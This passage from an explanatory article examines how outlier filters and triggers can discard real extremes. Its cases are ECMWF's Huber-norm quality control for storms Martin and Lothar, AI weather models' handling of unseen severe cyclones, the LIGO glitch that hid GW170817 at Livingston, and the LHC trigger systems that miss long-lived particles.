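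which is 7/16, or 0.44, at four standard deviations and 15/64, or 0.23, at eight. ECMWF fitted its own transition points to each type of observation, but $c = 1$ is within the usual range. Set beside the example above, the two rules compare as follows.

| Standard deviations from the background | Weight, "Gaussian plus flat" | Weight, Huber norm |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.98 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.81 | 0.56 |
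| 4 | 0.12 | 0.44 |
| 5 | 0.001 | 0.36 |
| 8 | 0 | 0.23 |
| 15 | 0 | 0.13 |

The Huber norm gives moderately odd readings less weight than the old rule did, and very odd readings more. This is safe because it limits how hard any one reading can pull on the analysis. The pull is roughly the reading's weight times its distance, which for $c = 1$ is $2 - 1/|x|$. It never exceeds the pull of a reading two standard deviations away that is given full weight, but it never fades to nothing either. Ten stations that all report a deep low pull ten times as hard as one. As the analysis moves towards them, their distances shrink and their weights rise, and ECMWF recalculates the weights three times in each cycle to allow for this.

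With this protection in place, ECMWF could relax the background check from about 5 standard deviations to about 15, which still rejects errors such as a temperature of zero kelvin. The change went into operation on 8 September 2009. In a trial on data from late 2008, the share of land-station pressure readings that failed the check fell from 0.58% to 0.19%, or from about 31,000 to about 10,000 of 5.4 million readings. Satellite and humidity data kept the old rule, partly because cloud and rain contaminate some satellite channels and produce large clusters of bad values.

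### What the new rule changed

In the rerun of Martin, the centre of the storm moved west, to its position in the station observations, and its lowest pressure fell from 970 to 968 hPa. The improvement for Lothar was smaller. ERA-Interim had placed Lothar well but made it far too weak, and the background check had rejected the lowest pressure readings. ECMWF repeated the analysis with the Huber norm and then with finer grids.

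| Analysis of Lothar, 26 December 1999, 06:00 UTC | Lowest pressure (hPa) |
|---|---|
| ERA-Interim, old rule, grid of roughly 80 km | 978.0 |
| Huber norm, same grid | 976.9 |
| Huber norm, grid of roughly 40 km | 974.3 |
| Lowest station reading | 962.4 |

ERA-Interim's lowest pressure for Lothar was 15.6 hPa above the lowest reading. The new outlier rule closed 1.1 hPa of that gap and the finer grid another 2.6, which left 11.9. Coarse resolution therefore mattered more than the filter here. A coarse grid also acts as a filter, because a value that represents a square 80 km wide can't show a pressure reached only in a storm's small core. Nobody ran the finer grid with the old rule, so the two effects can't be fully separated, but more lenient treatment of outliers clearly could not have recovered Lothar's true depth alone.

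Rejecting readings can also worsen forecasts far from where the readings were taken. In early June 2008, several centres' five-day forecasts for Europe were exceptionally bad. ECMWF traced its own poor forecast to balloon and aircraft readings from about 12 km above North America. The background check had rejected some of these readings, most of which were only just outside its limits. With the Huber norm, the system used all of them, and its five-day forecast for Europe improved drastically. The Huber norm also lowered the central pressure in the analyses of hurricanes Ike and Bill and typhoon Hagupit. Pressure measurements confirmed that this was an improvement for the two hurricanes.

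These effects barely showed in average scores. Over three months of tests in 2008, the new rule improved scores slightly in Europe and in the northern hemisphere as a whole, but not in the southern hemisphere. Someone who saw only those averages might reasonably have decided that the change wasn't worth the effort.

### The faulty station in Antarctica

During testing, ECMWF found that the relaxed check could also accept bad data. An Antarctic station was reporting its pressure every hour with an almost constant error of 18 hPa, very likely because the system had the wrong altitude for it. Few other instruments were close enough to compare it with. At first, even the relaxed check rejected nearly all the station's reports. On 26 December 1999, while Lothar was crossing France, the gap between the station's reports and the background narrowed slightly, and the check accepted some of them.

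Each hourly report from the station had only a small weight, but they all had the same error, so together they shifted the analysis towards the station's false value. The next background therefore started closer to that value, and the station's reports pulled it further. After four more cycles, the background had moved about 8 hPa in the wrong direction. This is an extreme case of correlated faults. Hourly reports from one badly recorded site are close to a single observation repeated many times, but the system counted them as separate pieces of evidence.

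A second safeguard then made the error permanent. ECMWF's software could estimate a station's steady bias and subtract it, but only up to 15 hPa, which had been enough while the background check was strict. This station's true error exceeded that limit. Once the analysis had drifted towards the station's readings, the apparent error fell to about 9 hPa, so the software subtracted 9 hPa and from then on treated the false analysis as correct. When the team raised the limit to 25 hPa, the software subtracted 17 hPa and the problem disappeared. Tavolato and Isaksen say they noticed it only because they had a control run to compare with.

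### Judging a reading by its neighbours

Dee and his colleagues at NASA had tried another approach to the same French storm. Their adaptive buddy check tests whether nearby readings support an unusual one, and it allows larger differences when the weather is highly variable.

The check first marks as suspect every reading more than two standard deviations from the background, without rejecting any. It then predicts what each suspect reading ought to be from the unsuspicious readings around it, and accepts the suspect if it lies within $3\alpha$ standard deviations of the prediction. The factor $\alpha$ makes the check adaptive:

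$$\alpha^2 = \frac{1}{m}\,\mathbf{y}^{T} S^{-1}\,\mathbf{y}$$

Here $\mathbf{y}$ lists the differences between the $m$ unsuspicious neighbouring readings and the background forecast, and $S$ describes how large such differences normally are and how they vary together. If the neighbouring readings are twice as far from the forecast as usual, $\alpha$ is 2 and the tolerance doubles. The system adds suspect readings that pass to the unsuspicious group and retests the rest, repeating until no more pass. In January 2000 NASA's system marked 9.4% of land-station pressures as suspect and finally rejected 1.2%.

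Dee and colleagues ran the check on Martin with and without the adaptive factor. With fixed tolerances, the analysed low at 18:00 UTC was 978.8 hPa, while the three lowest readings averaged 968.8 hPa. With adaptive tolerances, the analysed low fell to 973.6 hPa, closing about half the gap. The check also rejected a ship's report of 879.8 hPa, plainly an error, one digit away from a believable 979.8 hPa.

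The check still rejected some good readings. A station on the French coast reported 971.3 hPa at 17:00, 976.8 an hour later and 982.8 an hour after that, as expected from a fast storm moving inland. The system treated all reports within a six-hour window as simultaneous, so the station's two later reports helped make its first one look wrong. Earlier that day, the check had also rejected seven ship reports, all probably accurate, that showed pressure falling about 10 hPa within a few hours. Wind readings from nearby buoys also indicated a developing storm, but the check compared pressures only with other pressures.

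In France the two methods had much the same effect, and Tavolato and Isaksen preferred the Huber norm mainly because it was simpler to build into their system. The methods differ more where observations are scarce. If a violent storm passes over a few isolated stations and all their readings fail the first test, the buddy check has no trusted neighbours to compare them with and rejects them all. The Huber norm would give those readings some influence, which is also how the faulty Antarctic station affected the analysis. At any single moment, a lone station reading 18 hPa too low because of a wrong altitude looks just like one under a real storm. Past readings from the station can distinguish the two cases, because an altitude error persists long after a storm would have passed.

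### An AI weather model that never saw a severe cyclone

All these filters act on observations before a forecast begins. In the past few years, neural networks trained on decades of weather data have started to produce the forecast itself. They can also miss a storm if their training data contained nothing like it.

In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) tested this directly. A gray swan is an event that is physically possible but absent from the record. Since nobody can test a model on storms that have never happened, the researchers removed known storms from the training data and trained FourCastNet from scratch. FourCastNet predicts the global atmosphere six hours ahead, then uses its own output as input to forecast further ahead. Its training data came from the years 1979 to 2015 of ERA5, ECMWF's successor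 to ERA-Interim.

They prepared five versions of these data:

- the full set;
- a set without any moment when the pressure somewhere in the tropics was below 988 hPa, which removes roughly all tropical cyclones of Category 3 and above, and a quarter of the data;
- a control set that was just as short but kept all the severe cyclones;
- a set without the severe cyclones of the western Pacific;
- a set without those of the North Atlantic.

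They trained 25 networks, five on each training set, from different random starting points. They tested the networks on 20 storms from 2018 to 2023 that reached Category 5, the highest category, which in ERA5 meant a pressure below 970 hPa for at least 12 hours. Each network made 51 forecasts per storm from slightly different initial conditions, so each training set yielded 5,100 forecasts.

For Hurricane Lee in 2023, almost all the forecasts from networks trained on severe cyclones fell below 970 hPa, though about a day late. Every forecast from networks trained without them had Lee weaken at first and then recover slowly, and none got below 980 hPa in five days. Across all 20 storms, the networks trained without severe cyclones forecast the early strengthening fairly well until the pressure neared 988 hPa, the lowest tropical value in their training data. Then the strengthening slowed sharply.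 When a storm was already below 988 hPa at the start of a forecast, these networks made it weaken, even though the input contained its true intensity. A few runs reached 970 hPa, but only because the simulation had become unstable and was about to break down.

A denoiser makes a similar error when it pulls an extreme value towards the images it was trained on. In both cases, a reader can't tell from the output that anything is wrong, because the forecast shows a plausible, moderate cyclone just as the denoised image looks normal. The usual quality measures don't reveal the error either. The networks trained without severe cyclones scored about as well as the others on global weather, tropical weather, weak cyclones, and even the paths of the Category 5 storms. The control set rules out the shorter training period as the cause of the underestimates.

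Training on severe storms from another ocean helped. Networks trained without any severe western Pacific cyclones still forecast that storms there would strengthen, often to well below 970 hPa. For 3 of the 13 western Pacific storms, they did about as well as networks trained on the full data. The result for the North Atlantic was similar. Winter storms from higher latitudes did not help, although they often have pressures below 988 hPa and were still plentiful in the reduced training data. Sun and colleagues attribute this to differences in physics. A tropical cyclone draws its energy from condensing water vapour and has its strongest winds near the centre, while a winter storm draws its energy from the contrast between warm and cold air. The networks therefore needed examples of the same kind of storm, not just storms with similar pressures.

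A follow-up, *Predicting regional gray swans via translocation*, applies the idea to the rain that flooded Dubai in 2024, which was unprecedented there. Smart Cities Dive (2026) reports that the researchers reached the same conclusion, that a model can forecast an event that is new to one region if it has occasionally happened in another.

The lack of examples explains the networks' failure better than their violation of a basic physical law does. The team checked the balance in a cyclone between the pressure difference that draws air inward and the forces that push it outward. Networks trained on the full and the reduced data broke this law about equally badly near the centre, yet those trained on the full data forecast the storms much better. Giving rare events more weight in training can't help when the data contain none. One possible remedy is to create artificial examples. In *Gray Swan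 Factory*, Hakim and Agrawal (2026) made small changes to the starting conditions of Hurricane Fiona (2022) until a weather model turned it into a storm with a track like that of Hurricane Sandy in 2012 and a central pressure more than 20 hPa lower. They suggest using such storms as training data, among other purposes.

The experiment covers one model, FourCastNet, and one kind of weather. FourCastNet was an old design by 2025, and the team chose it because it was public and took little computing power to train. They expect the result to hold for newer models, which learn in much the same way, but they call this speculation.

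### Google DeepMind's hurricane model

The strongest evidence against such suppression comes from forecasts of real storms. *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* (Alet, Andersson and colleagues, 2026) describes WeatherNext Cyclones, a model from Google DeepMind. For storms in 2023 and 2024, its average error in position five days ahead was 230 km, compared with 370 km for ECMWF's physics-based forecasts. Earlier AI models predicted storms' paths well but not their strength. WeatherNext Cyclones also predicted wind speed better than the leading American high-resolution hurricane model, with an error 3.75 knots smaller at three days. It was also better at predicting which storms would strengthen by 30 knots or more within a day. On a score that divides correct warnings by the sum of correct warnings, false alarms and misses, it reached 0.5, while other models stayed just below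 0.3.

DeepMind's model has performed just as well in 2026. *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* (Lowry, 2026) reports that by early September it was predicting storm paths in the Atlantic and eastern Pacific more accurately than any other public model and the official forecasts of the US National Hurricane Center. In October, it placed the landfall of Hurricane Isaias on the western Florida Panhandle from the start. Conventional models had first forecast a track towards Louisiana, according to *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* (Meszaros, 2026). This success should not be credited to other AI models, and *New Post-Isaias Analyses Show Not All AI Models are Created Equal* (Lowry, 2026) warns against lumping them together.

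Alet and colleagues conclude that their results challenge the view that machine learning does badly on extreme events. They are right about extremes that are in the record. Their model, built at DeepMind, trained on decades of weather that included the severe cyclones and on a database of nearly 5,000 observed cyclones, with extra weight on the strength and position of each. Sun's networks failed because such storms were missing from their data. The two results agree quite well, since both suggest that a network can learn rare storms if its training contains enough of them. How DeepMind's model would handle a cyclone much stronger than any on record remains unknown.

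WeatherNext Cyclones also helps people see rare outcomes because it takes little compute to run and can produce 1,000 forecasts of a storm. With 50 forecasts, the smallest probability above zero that a forecaster can read off is 2%. For someone whose precautions cost a thousandth of the loss they would prevent, 1,000 forecasts made seven days ahead were worth more than 50 made five days ahead. The model's errors overlap with those of physics-based models no more than those models' errors overlap with one another, so its agreement with them is some evidence that they are right.

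### Weak storms in the training data

AI weather models are trained on reanalyses, which leave out readings that a filter rejected. A network trained on ERA-Interim would have learned a version of the storm Martin that was too weak and too far east. ERA5 should have less of this problem, because ECMWF built it on a 2016 version of its system, well after it switched to the Huber norm.

ERA5 still makes tropical cyclones much too weak. An older version of the hurricane scale put Category 5 storms below 920 hPa, but Sun's test set the threshold within ERA5 at 970 hPa. Only 20 storms reached even that threshold in the test's six years, whereas five to seven real Category 5 storms a year would make 30 to 42. One reason, according to *Global Forecasting of Tropical Cyclone Intensity Using Neural Weather Models* (2025), is that ERA5's values are averages over grid cells, while the official storm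 records give the wind at a point. A model that copies ERA5 perfectly therefore still can't produce realistic intensities directly.

None of these studies separates the effect of rejected observations from the other causes of this weakness. Hurricanes Ike and Bill show that rejecting observations can weaken a cyclone in the analysis, but in the western Pacific there are usually no pressure readings from the centre to reject. ERA5's grid is also coarse. Its cells are about 28 km wide, and a cyclone's strongest winds often occupy a ring not much wider than that. Judging by Lothar, the grid is probably the larger cause.

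The weakness persists after further training. Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, tested several AI models on 178 tropical cyclones. Two had been trained on ERA5 and then on ECMWF's newer operational analyses, in which cyclones are stronger. One of these, DeepMind's FGN, assigned a higher probability to the storm's true position than ECMWF's physics-based forecasts did for about 90% of the storms compared in 2025. Both AI models still forecast peak winds that were too weak, and their spread of intensities stayed close to ERA5's.

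Evaluation methods can hide the same flaw. Researchers often evaluate AI weather models by comparing them with ERA5, so a model that copies ERA5's weak cyclones scores better than one that forecasts the true wind speed. Chalumeau and colleagues warn that agreement with ERA5 does not prove that a model's intensities are realistic, and that physics-based forecasts with stronger winds than ERA5 are not necessarily too strong. Detecting the error requires a record from outside the reanalysis.

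DeepMind also trained WeatherNext Cyclones on a database of observed cyclones. The model learned to predict a storm's strength separately instead of taking it from the gridded winds, using the same coarse picture of the atmosphere that had led to errors in earlier models. Its success suggests that the grid blurred the peak winds but preserved evidence of them in the surrounding weather. The network could learn this relationship only because experts had already compiled the true intensities storm by storm.

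WeatherNext Cyclones still starts every forecast from ECMWF's analysis, so it misses any observations that ECMWF's filters reject that day. This dependence is starting to weaken. Ars Technica's *Update to Google’s AI weather model improves forecast accuracy* (2026) reports that the newest version, WeatherNext 3, takes in some satellite data directly, which shortens the delay before a forecast. Alet and colleagues expect future systems to work from raw observations. Such a network would have to learn which readings to discount, and its rule would be much harder to inspect than ECMWF's limit of 15 standard deviations.

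## GW170817: a gravitational-wave signal missed in one detector's automated search

Physicists who search for gravitational waves have only a few instruments to compare, whereas forecasters can check a doubtful pressure reading against dozens of neighbouring stations. Pairs of black holes or neutron stars send out these waves as they spiral together. The waves stretch and squeeze space very slightly, and a detector measures this by using a laser to compare the lengths of two perpendicular arms. LIGO runs two detectors, at Hanford in Washington and Livingston in Louisiana, and a third detector, Virgo, is in Italy. On 17 August 2017, the first signal detected from two merging neutron stars, GW170817, reached all three. It was strongest at Livingston, but the automated search did not register it there.

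### Templates, glitches and coincidence

The waves are so weak that software has to look for a known shape in the noise. As two bodies spiral inwards, their signal rises in frequency and strength until they merge, a pattern called a chirp. Sachdev, Caudill and colleagues (2019), in *The GstLAL Search Analysis Methods for Compact Binary Mergers*, describe GstLAL, the program that first found GW170817. It held about 677,000 templates, which are predicted waveforms for different masses and spins. It slid each one along the data and calculated

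$$x(t) = \int \hat{h}(\tau)\,\hat{d}(\tau + t)\,d\tau$$

where $\hat{h}$ is the template and $\hat{d}$ the data, both rescaled so that the noise is equally strong at every frequency. Where the data contain the template's shape, the products add up instead of cancelling. The total, combined with that from a copy of the template shifted by a quarter of a cycle, gives the signal-to-noise ratio. Whenever this ratio peaked above 4 in either LIGO detector, GstLAL recorded a trigger, meaning a possible signal.

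False triggers come mainly from glitches, which are short bursts of noise from the instrument or its surroundings. *PINCH* (Yarbrough, Guimaraes and colleagues, 2025) describes an image classifier that sorts glitches into 23 known shapes. Some glitches come from stray laser light, while others have no known source. A loud glitch can produce a high signal-to-noise ratio even with a template it hardly resembles, so GstLAL also checks whether the ratio rises and falls around its peak as the template predicts.

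Coincidence gives much stronger protection. GstLAL looked for triggers from the same template in both LIGO detectors, no further apart than the time light takes to travel between them (about 10 milliseconds) plus 5 milliseconds for timing errors. If the detectors produce false triggers independently at rates $r_1$ and $r_2$, and $w$ is the largest gap allowed, accidental pairs occur at the rate

$$r_{\text{pair}} = 2w\,r_1 r_2$$

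If each detector produces one false trigger a minute, or 1,440 a day, only about 0.7 pairs a day fall within 15 milliseconds of each other. Requiring both triggers in a pair to match the same template reduces the number further.

### What happened on 17 August

*GW170817* (Abbott et al., 2017) reports that the signal spent about 100 seconds in the detectors' sensitive range, but the automated search, GstLAL, registered it only at Hanford. At Livingston, a glitch 1.1 seconds before the merger overloaded a converter in the system that controls the position of the mirrors. The overload lasted less than 5 milliseconds, but it kept the search from registering a trigger there. Glitches of this kind occur independently in each LIGO detector every few hours, and their cause was unknown. A transfer delay held up Virgo's data.

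In LIGO's first observing run, which ended in January 2016, GstLAL accepted only triggers that coincided in both detectors, so under those rules it would not have reported GW170817. By 2017 its live search also ranked triggers from single detectors. The Fermi satellite provided independent evidence by detecting a burst of gamma rays 1.7 seconds after the merger. When people looked at plots of frequency against time, they saw a long, clear chirp at both LIGO sites, with the glitch cutting across it at Livingston. The signal-to-noise ratio was 26.4 at Livingston and 18.8 at Hanford.

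Astronomers needed the Livingston data to work out where to point their telescopes. After analysts removed the glitch, data from the two LIGO detectors narrowed the source to 190 square degrees of sky, and adding Virgo's data reduced that to 31. Virgo's signal-to-noise ratio was only 2.0, too low for a trigger, but the weakness of the signal there ruled out many directions. Astronomers then found light from the collision near the galaxy NGC 4993. The light peaked within a day or two and faded quickly, so they might have missed it if the delay had been much longer.

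The gravitational-wave signal itself was less likely to be lost. The raw data were saved, and later searches that removed the glitch ranked GW170817 as the most significant event in 5.9 days of data. By one search's estimate, noise would produce such an event only once in 1.1 million years. If Hanford had been switched off that day, these searches or the gamma-ray burst might still have led people to the signal in the Livingston data, but perhaps too late for telescopes to observe the source.

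### Cutting out the glitch or modelling it

In *Mitigation of the instrumental noise transient in gravitational-wave data surrounding GW170817*, Pankow, Chatziioannou and colleagues (2018) compare three ways to remove the glitch. The quickest method set 0.2 seconds of data to zero, fading the data out over the half second before and back in over the half second after. This removed the glitch along with the part of the signal that arrived at the same time. The team used this method for the first sky map because speed mattered most. The second method removed only the frequencies that the glitch affected. The third, a program called BayesWave, modeled the glitch and subtracted it, which took days.

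To measure how much each method of removing the glitch damaged the signal, researchers added a simulated signal like GW170817 to clean data recorded less than half an hour after the real one, then applied each method as if a glitch were there. Zeroing the data reduced the signal-to-noise ratio at Livingston by about 7% and made the source look slightly further away than it was. The frequency-limited cut reduced the ratio by about 2%, and BayesWave changed almost nothing.

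BayesWave describes the data as a sum of wavelets, short wave packets with five adjustable numbers each. A real gravitational wave has the same source wherever it is measured, so one set of $N$ wavelets can describe it in every detector, with four more numbers for its direction and polarisation. A glitch appears in one detector only, so the glitch model needs a separate set of wavelets for each of the $N_d$ detectors:

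$$\text{signal: } 5N + 4 \qquad\qquad \text{glitch: } 5N_d N$$

With two detectors and ten wavelets, the signal model has 54 adjustable numbers and the glitch model has 100. When both models fit equally well, Bayesian statistics favours the one with fewer adjustable numbers, so BayesWave assigns the power that the detectors share to the signal and the rest to the glitch. It then subtracts only the glitch. With a single detector, the counts are 54 and 50, so the signal model no longer has this advantage. Duration still helps to distinguish a signal from a glitch, because a neutron-star chirp lasts far longer than an overload.

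Nobody knows the true masses behind GW170817, so Pankow and colleagues couldn't use the event to check whether the subtraction worked. Instead, they added simulated signals to Livingston data around four real glitches of the same kind and estimated the masses with and without the subtraction. The table gives the two masses in each pair, in multiples of the Sun's mass.

| Simulated signal | True masses | Estimate with glitch left in | Estimate after subtraction |
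|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.64 and 1.16 | 24.4 and 2.8 | 1.64 and 1.16 |
| 2 | 1.38 and 1.37 | 61.2 and 8.2 | 1.60 and 1.19 |
| 3 | 1.38 and 1.37 | 40.2 and 6.2 | 1.59 and 1.20 |
| 4 | 1.68 and 1.13 | 38.7 and 5.8 | 1.62 and 1.17 |

With the glitch left in, the analysis misidentified pairs of neutron stars as pairs that included a large black hole. Its error ranges were also too narrow, since the true values lay several error ranges away from the estimates. With the glitch subtracted, the estimates for signals 2 and 3 still made the two masses more unequal than they were, but the same analysis without any noise gave nearly the same estimates, so the subtraction didn't cause the error.

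The test covered only four glitches of one kind, and other kinds are harder to remove. The LIGO, Virgo and KAGRA collaborations (KAGRA is a detector in Japan) still use BayesWave, according to the methods paper for their latest catalogue, *GWTC-5.0* (2026). But when noise is spread over a long time or many frequencies, they may leave out the affected data instead.

Search programs also cut out loud glitches automatically, which can remove real signals. In the first observing run, GstLAL zeroed any data more than 50 standard deviations from normal. When its developers tried lower thresholds, the program began to delete simulated signals from heavy black holes, which are loud. They later made the threshold rise with the mass in the template. Another program, MBTA, runs a second search without the cuts to find massive, loud mergers.

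### Signals that appear in only one detector

A real signal can appear in only one detector because the source lies in a direction where the others are nearly blind, or because the others are less sensitive or switched off. Still, there was a strong case for requiring a signal to appear in more than one detector at about the same time. *Inferring the intensity of Poisson processes*, a 1999 paper, says that searching for rare bursts with a single detector is impossible because nobody understands all the sources of noise well enough.

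Two detectors also let analysts measure how often noise alone produces what looks like a signal. They shift one detector's data in time against the other's by more than a wave could take to travel between them, then count the matches, which must all be accidental. By repeating this with many different shifts, they can turn a week or two of data into about 1,000 years of artificial noise. This method doesn't work with a single detector, and Sachdev and colleagues explain that its false-alarm rate can't be measured below one per length of the observation. If a trigger is stronger than anything in a month of noise, it might be a glitch that occurs about once a month or a signal so strong that noise would match it only once in a million years.

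Some search programs now estimate the rest by extrapolation. PyCBC fits a falling curve to the noise from one detector and extends it, but never rates a single-detector candidate as rarer than one false alarm in 1,000 years. It accepts such candidates only from templates longer than 0.3 seconds. MBTA accepts them only from lighter pairs, and GstLAL penalizes them and excludes the heaviest systems. These limits make sense because heavy black holes produce short signals that resemble glitches. As a result, a short signal from a very heavy pair, recorded by one detector, still has little chance of being reported.

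The programs can disagree sharply about candidates that enter the catalogue. The results paper for the same catalogue, also titled *GWTC-5.0* (2026), lists GW240420_175625, which arrived when only Hanford was observing. PyCBC gave it a 98% probability of being real and GstLAL gave it 2%. The catalogue includes it because only one program has to give a candidate a probability of at least 50%. Of the 161 candidates that passed this test between April 2024 and January 2025, all four programs accepted only 53. Requiring unanimity would have removed two thirds of the list, although one of the four programs looks only for black-hole pairs and analysed data from only the two LIGO detectors.

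The collaborations also publish 1,725 weaker candidates from that period and estimate that about 32 of them are real. Nobody can tell which ones, but other researchers can search the list for a match with another event, such as a gamma-ray burst.

Requiring coincidence between detectors can also suppress real signals indirectly. GstLAL builds its noise model from triggers that appear in one detector while others are running. If one of these triggers is a real signal, including it in the model makes similar signals look more like noise later. Joshi, Tsukada and Hanna (2023), in *Background Filter*, measured this effect by adding 868 simulated signals to a week of data, about 200 of them loud enough to find. For heavier black holes, the volume of space and time the search could cover shrank by about 20–30%.

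Their remedy records signal-like triggers within a 10-second window around each reported candidate. Once a person confirms that the candidate is real, the program removes those triggers from the noise model. In the test this largely undid the damage, though the team knew exactly when every simulated signal occurred. *Improved ranking statistics of the GstLAL inspiral search for compact binary coalescences* (2023) explains that a person makes the decision because automatic removal might delete real noise and make false alarms look significant. In the latest catalogue, GstLAL applies the correction only around candidates from its live search, so a real signal that the live search never reported can remain in the noise model.

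### Automated vetting

The collaborations announced 80 candidates in the third observing run, from April 2019 to March 2020, and later withdrew 24 of them as noise. Between April 2024 and January 2025 they withdrew only 9 of 114. Better searches probably account for part of the improvement, but the collaborations also changed how they check candidates. Automated tests now examine the data around each important alert, and people join the first rapid check only if a test finds a possible problem. An expert still reviews every important candidate later.

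*Rapid data quality investigations of gravitational-wave events* (Davis, Yarbrough and colleagues, 2026) tested these tools on 79 alerts from the third run. Counting each working detector separately gave 204 cases. People had found a problem in 52 of them, and the tools flagged 50 of those, or 96%. The tools also flagged 37 of the 152 cases that people considered clean, a false alarm rate of 24%. A "problem" here means disturbed data near the candidate, which can happen with a real signal, as it did with GW170817, so the 24% is not the share of real signals rejected. The human labels are also an imperfect standard, since experts often disagree, and the team had to re-examine every case to make the labels consistent.

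Stricter thresholds would reduce false alarms, but the tools would miss more problems. When the false alarm rate was cut to 10%, they caught fewer than 75% of the problems. False alarms also add up across detectors. If each of three detectors passes a clean case 76% of the time, all three pass together only about 44% of the time. In a simulation of full automation, the tools caught every candidate with a problem but passed only 41% of the clean ones. People checking the flags would have overruled 45% of them, and only 24% of candidates would have needed no human attention.

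Some of the tests use machine learning. GSpyNetTree, a set of neural networks trained to recognise glitches, raised no false alarms in the trial but found only 37% of the problems. The classifier in *PINCH* learns from triggers recorded in quiet periods, then picks out triggers that a glitch probably caused. Yarbrough and colleagues use it to study glitches, so its mistakes don't remove candidates. A learned classifier has more influence on detection in cWB, a search program that looks for bursts of energy shared between detectors without using templates. The classifier multiplies each candidate's score by a number between 0 (glitch) and 1 (signal), so a wrong value near 0 can lower a real event's score enough for the search to miss it. Its developers trained it on simulated black-hole mergers and report that it works on many variations of them, but an entirely different kind of signal would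 be a harder test.

Glitchfind, the most sensitive test in the trial, found 83% of the problems. It subtracts the best-fitting template from the data and checks for leftover power. If no template matches the shape of a real signal, some of the signal will remain after the subtraction and may look like a glitch. Davis and colleagues say this has been a concern for only a few real signals so far, and that automated decisions should allow for overlapping signals, waves that depart from general relativity and unexpected shapes. At present, a person would review such a signal if it were flagged and could overrule the software.

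## Collision data discarded at the Large Hadron Collider

Analysts could recover GW170817 at Livingston because LIGO had saved the raw data. The Large Hadron Collider (LHC), at the CERN laboratory near Geneva, produces far too much data to save it all. Two beams of protons circle its 27 km ring in opposite directions, in bunches 25 nanoseconds apart, and the bunches cross inside detectors that measure the particles that come out. The two largest general-purpose detectors are ATLAS and CMS. About 30 million crossings a second produce collisions, typically around 50 per crossing. The full record of one crossing, called an event, takes up about a megabyte, so saving everything would mean writing 30 terabytes a second.

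A system called the trigger therefore decides which events to keep while the beams are running, and the rest are gone for good.

### Two decisions, the first in microseconds

The first stage, level 1, consists of custom electronics. It uses coarse data from the calorimeters, which absorb particles and measure their energy, and from the outer chambers, which detect muons. Muons are heavy relatives of the electron that pass through nearly everything else in the detector. At CMS, level 1 has about 4 microseconds to accept or reject a collision. At ATLAS, it has less than 2.5 microseconds, according to *The ATLAS Trigger System for LHC Run 3 and Trigger performance* (2024).

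Level 1 can pass on only about 100,000 events a second. *Enriching the physics program of the CMS experiment via data scouting* (2024) calls this a hard limit because the electronics that read out the detector can't transmit more. If level 1 accepted more, the detector would miss new events while it was still sending old ones.

The second stage, the high-level trigger, is software that runs on a computer farm and can use the full detector data. In 2018 CMS could spend about 0.6 seconds on each event, which meant processing about 60,000 events at once when 100,000 arrived each second. This limit is less rigid than the first stage's, since CMS can buy more computers. The current rates come from *Performance of heavy-flavour jet identification in the CMS high-level trigger* (2026) and *Performance of the ATLAS tau trigger in Run 3 and future prospects* (2026).

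| Events per second | CMS | ATLAS |
|---|---|---|
| Bunch crossings | about 30 million | 40 million (nominal) |
| After level 1 | up to 110,000 | up to 100,000 |
| After the high-level trigger | a few thousand | about 3,000 |

ATLAS thus keeps roughly one crossing in 13,000. Most of the loss is harmless, because the great majority of collisions repeat processes that physicists have already measured in enormous numbers. But rejected events never reach the archive, and Vami (2026) writes in *Model-independent searches and anomaly detection at the CMS experiment* that an event rejected online "can never be recovered."

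Meteorologists can't repeat the storm Martin to replace the readings they lost, but physicists can use the collider to produce the same kind of particle again. If they discover that a trigger was wrong, they can fix it and look in next year's data. They can't recover the collisions it already discarded, however, so a bad rule may waste years of running.

### A particle that decays too far out

Trigger designers need some idea of what to look for, and most of the particles they had in mind decay almost at the collision point. Various theories, including some about dark matter, also predict particles that travel centimetres or metres before decaying. *Strategy and performance of the CMS long-lived particle trigger program* (2026) explains that trigger software generally assumes prompt decays, because searching for tracks that could start anywhere takes much more computing. Such a search also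 finds more false tracks. In the high-level trigger, their share rises from 8% for tracks that point back to the beam to 35% for those that miss it by 10 cm.

The assumption is reasonable, but it causes the high-level trigger's efficiency at finding tracks to drop quickly once they start more than about 1 cm from the beam. The slower software that physicists run afterwards can find many such tracks, but only in events that the trigger kept.

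Level 1 had a related problem with muons. It estimates a muon's momentum from how strongly the detector's magnetic field bends its path, and it used to assume that the path began at the beam. This made the estimate too low for muons that began well off to one side, so they could fail the trigger's momentum threshold. This combines two of the ways to lose a true anomaly, since the electronics first distorted the reading to fit the usual case and then rejected it. From 2022 CMS added momentum estimates that don't make this assumption, along with new high-level triggers. Together they made CMS two to four times as efficient at catching one hypothetical particle, a long-lived "dark photon" that decays into two muons.

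The loss was much worse for a neutral particle that reaches the muon chambers before it decays. In the thick steel between the chambers, its decay starts a shower of particles that leaves far more hits than a muon would. Abbott, Acosta and colleagues (2026), in *High Multiplicity Trigger for Long-Lived Particles in CMS detector*, report that CMS had no trigger for such showers until 2022. Searches had to rely on other features of the event, such as a large imbalance in momentum, as if an unseen particle had carried some away. In simulations of Higgs bosons that decay into two long-lived particles, triggering on this imbalance kept only about 1% of the signal.

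The new trigger counts the hits in each chamber and fires when the count exceeds a threshold. It is more than 30 times as efficient as the imbalance trigger on the same simulated decays, and it takes up only 1–2% of level 1's output. The chambers could already register these showers, so the team mainly had to reprogram the electronics that read them. If Higgs bosons had decayed this way between 2015 and 2018, the imbalance trigger would have discarded about 99% of those decays.

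### Random samples, fixed fractions and smaller records

The most basic safeguard is to keep some crossings regardless of what they contain. CMS calls this sample Zero Bias. Zipper (2024) describes it as a dataset with no triggers, in which CMS saves everything for small slices of time. The shower trigger's designers used Zero Bias to find out how often ordinary collisions would exceed a given number of hits. Like any audit sample, it keeps rare events at the same tiny rate as everything else, so it is no good for catching them directly.

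Triggers can also keep only a fixed fraction of the events that meet their conditions, which physicists call prescaling. If a trigger keeps every hundredth event, it can use much looser conditions without taking up more storage. Because physicists know the fraction, they can scale the counts back up and check how many good events a stricter trigger misses. For a very rare process, though, prescaling by 100 still discards 99% of the signal.

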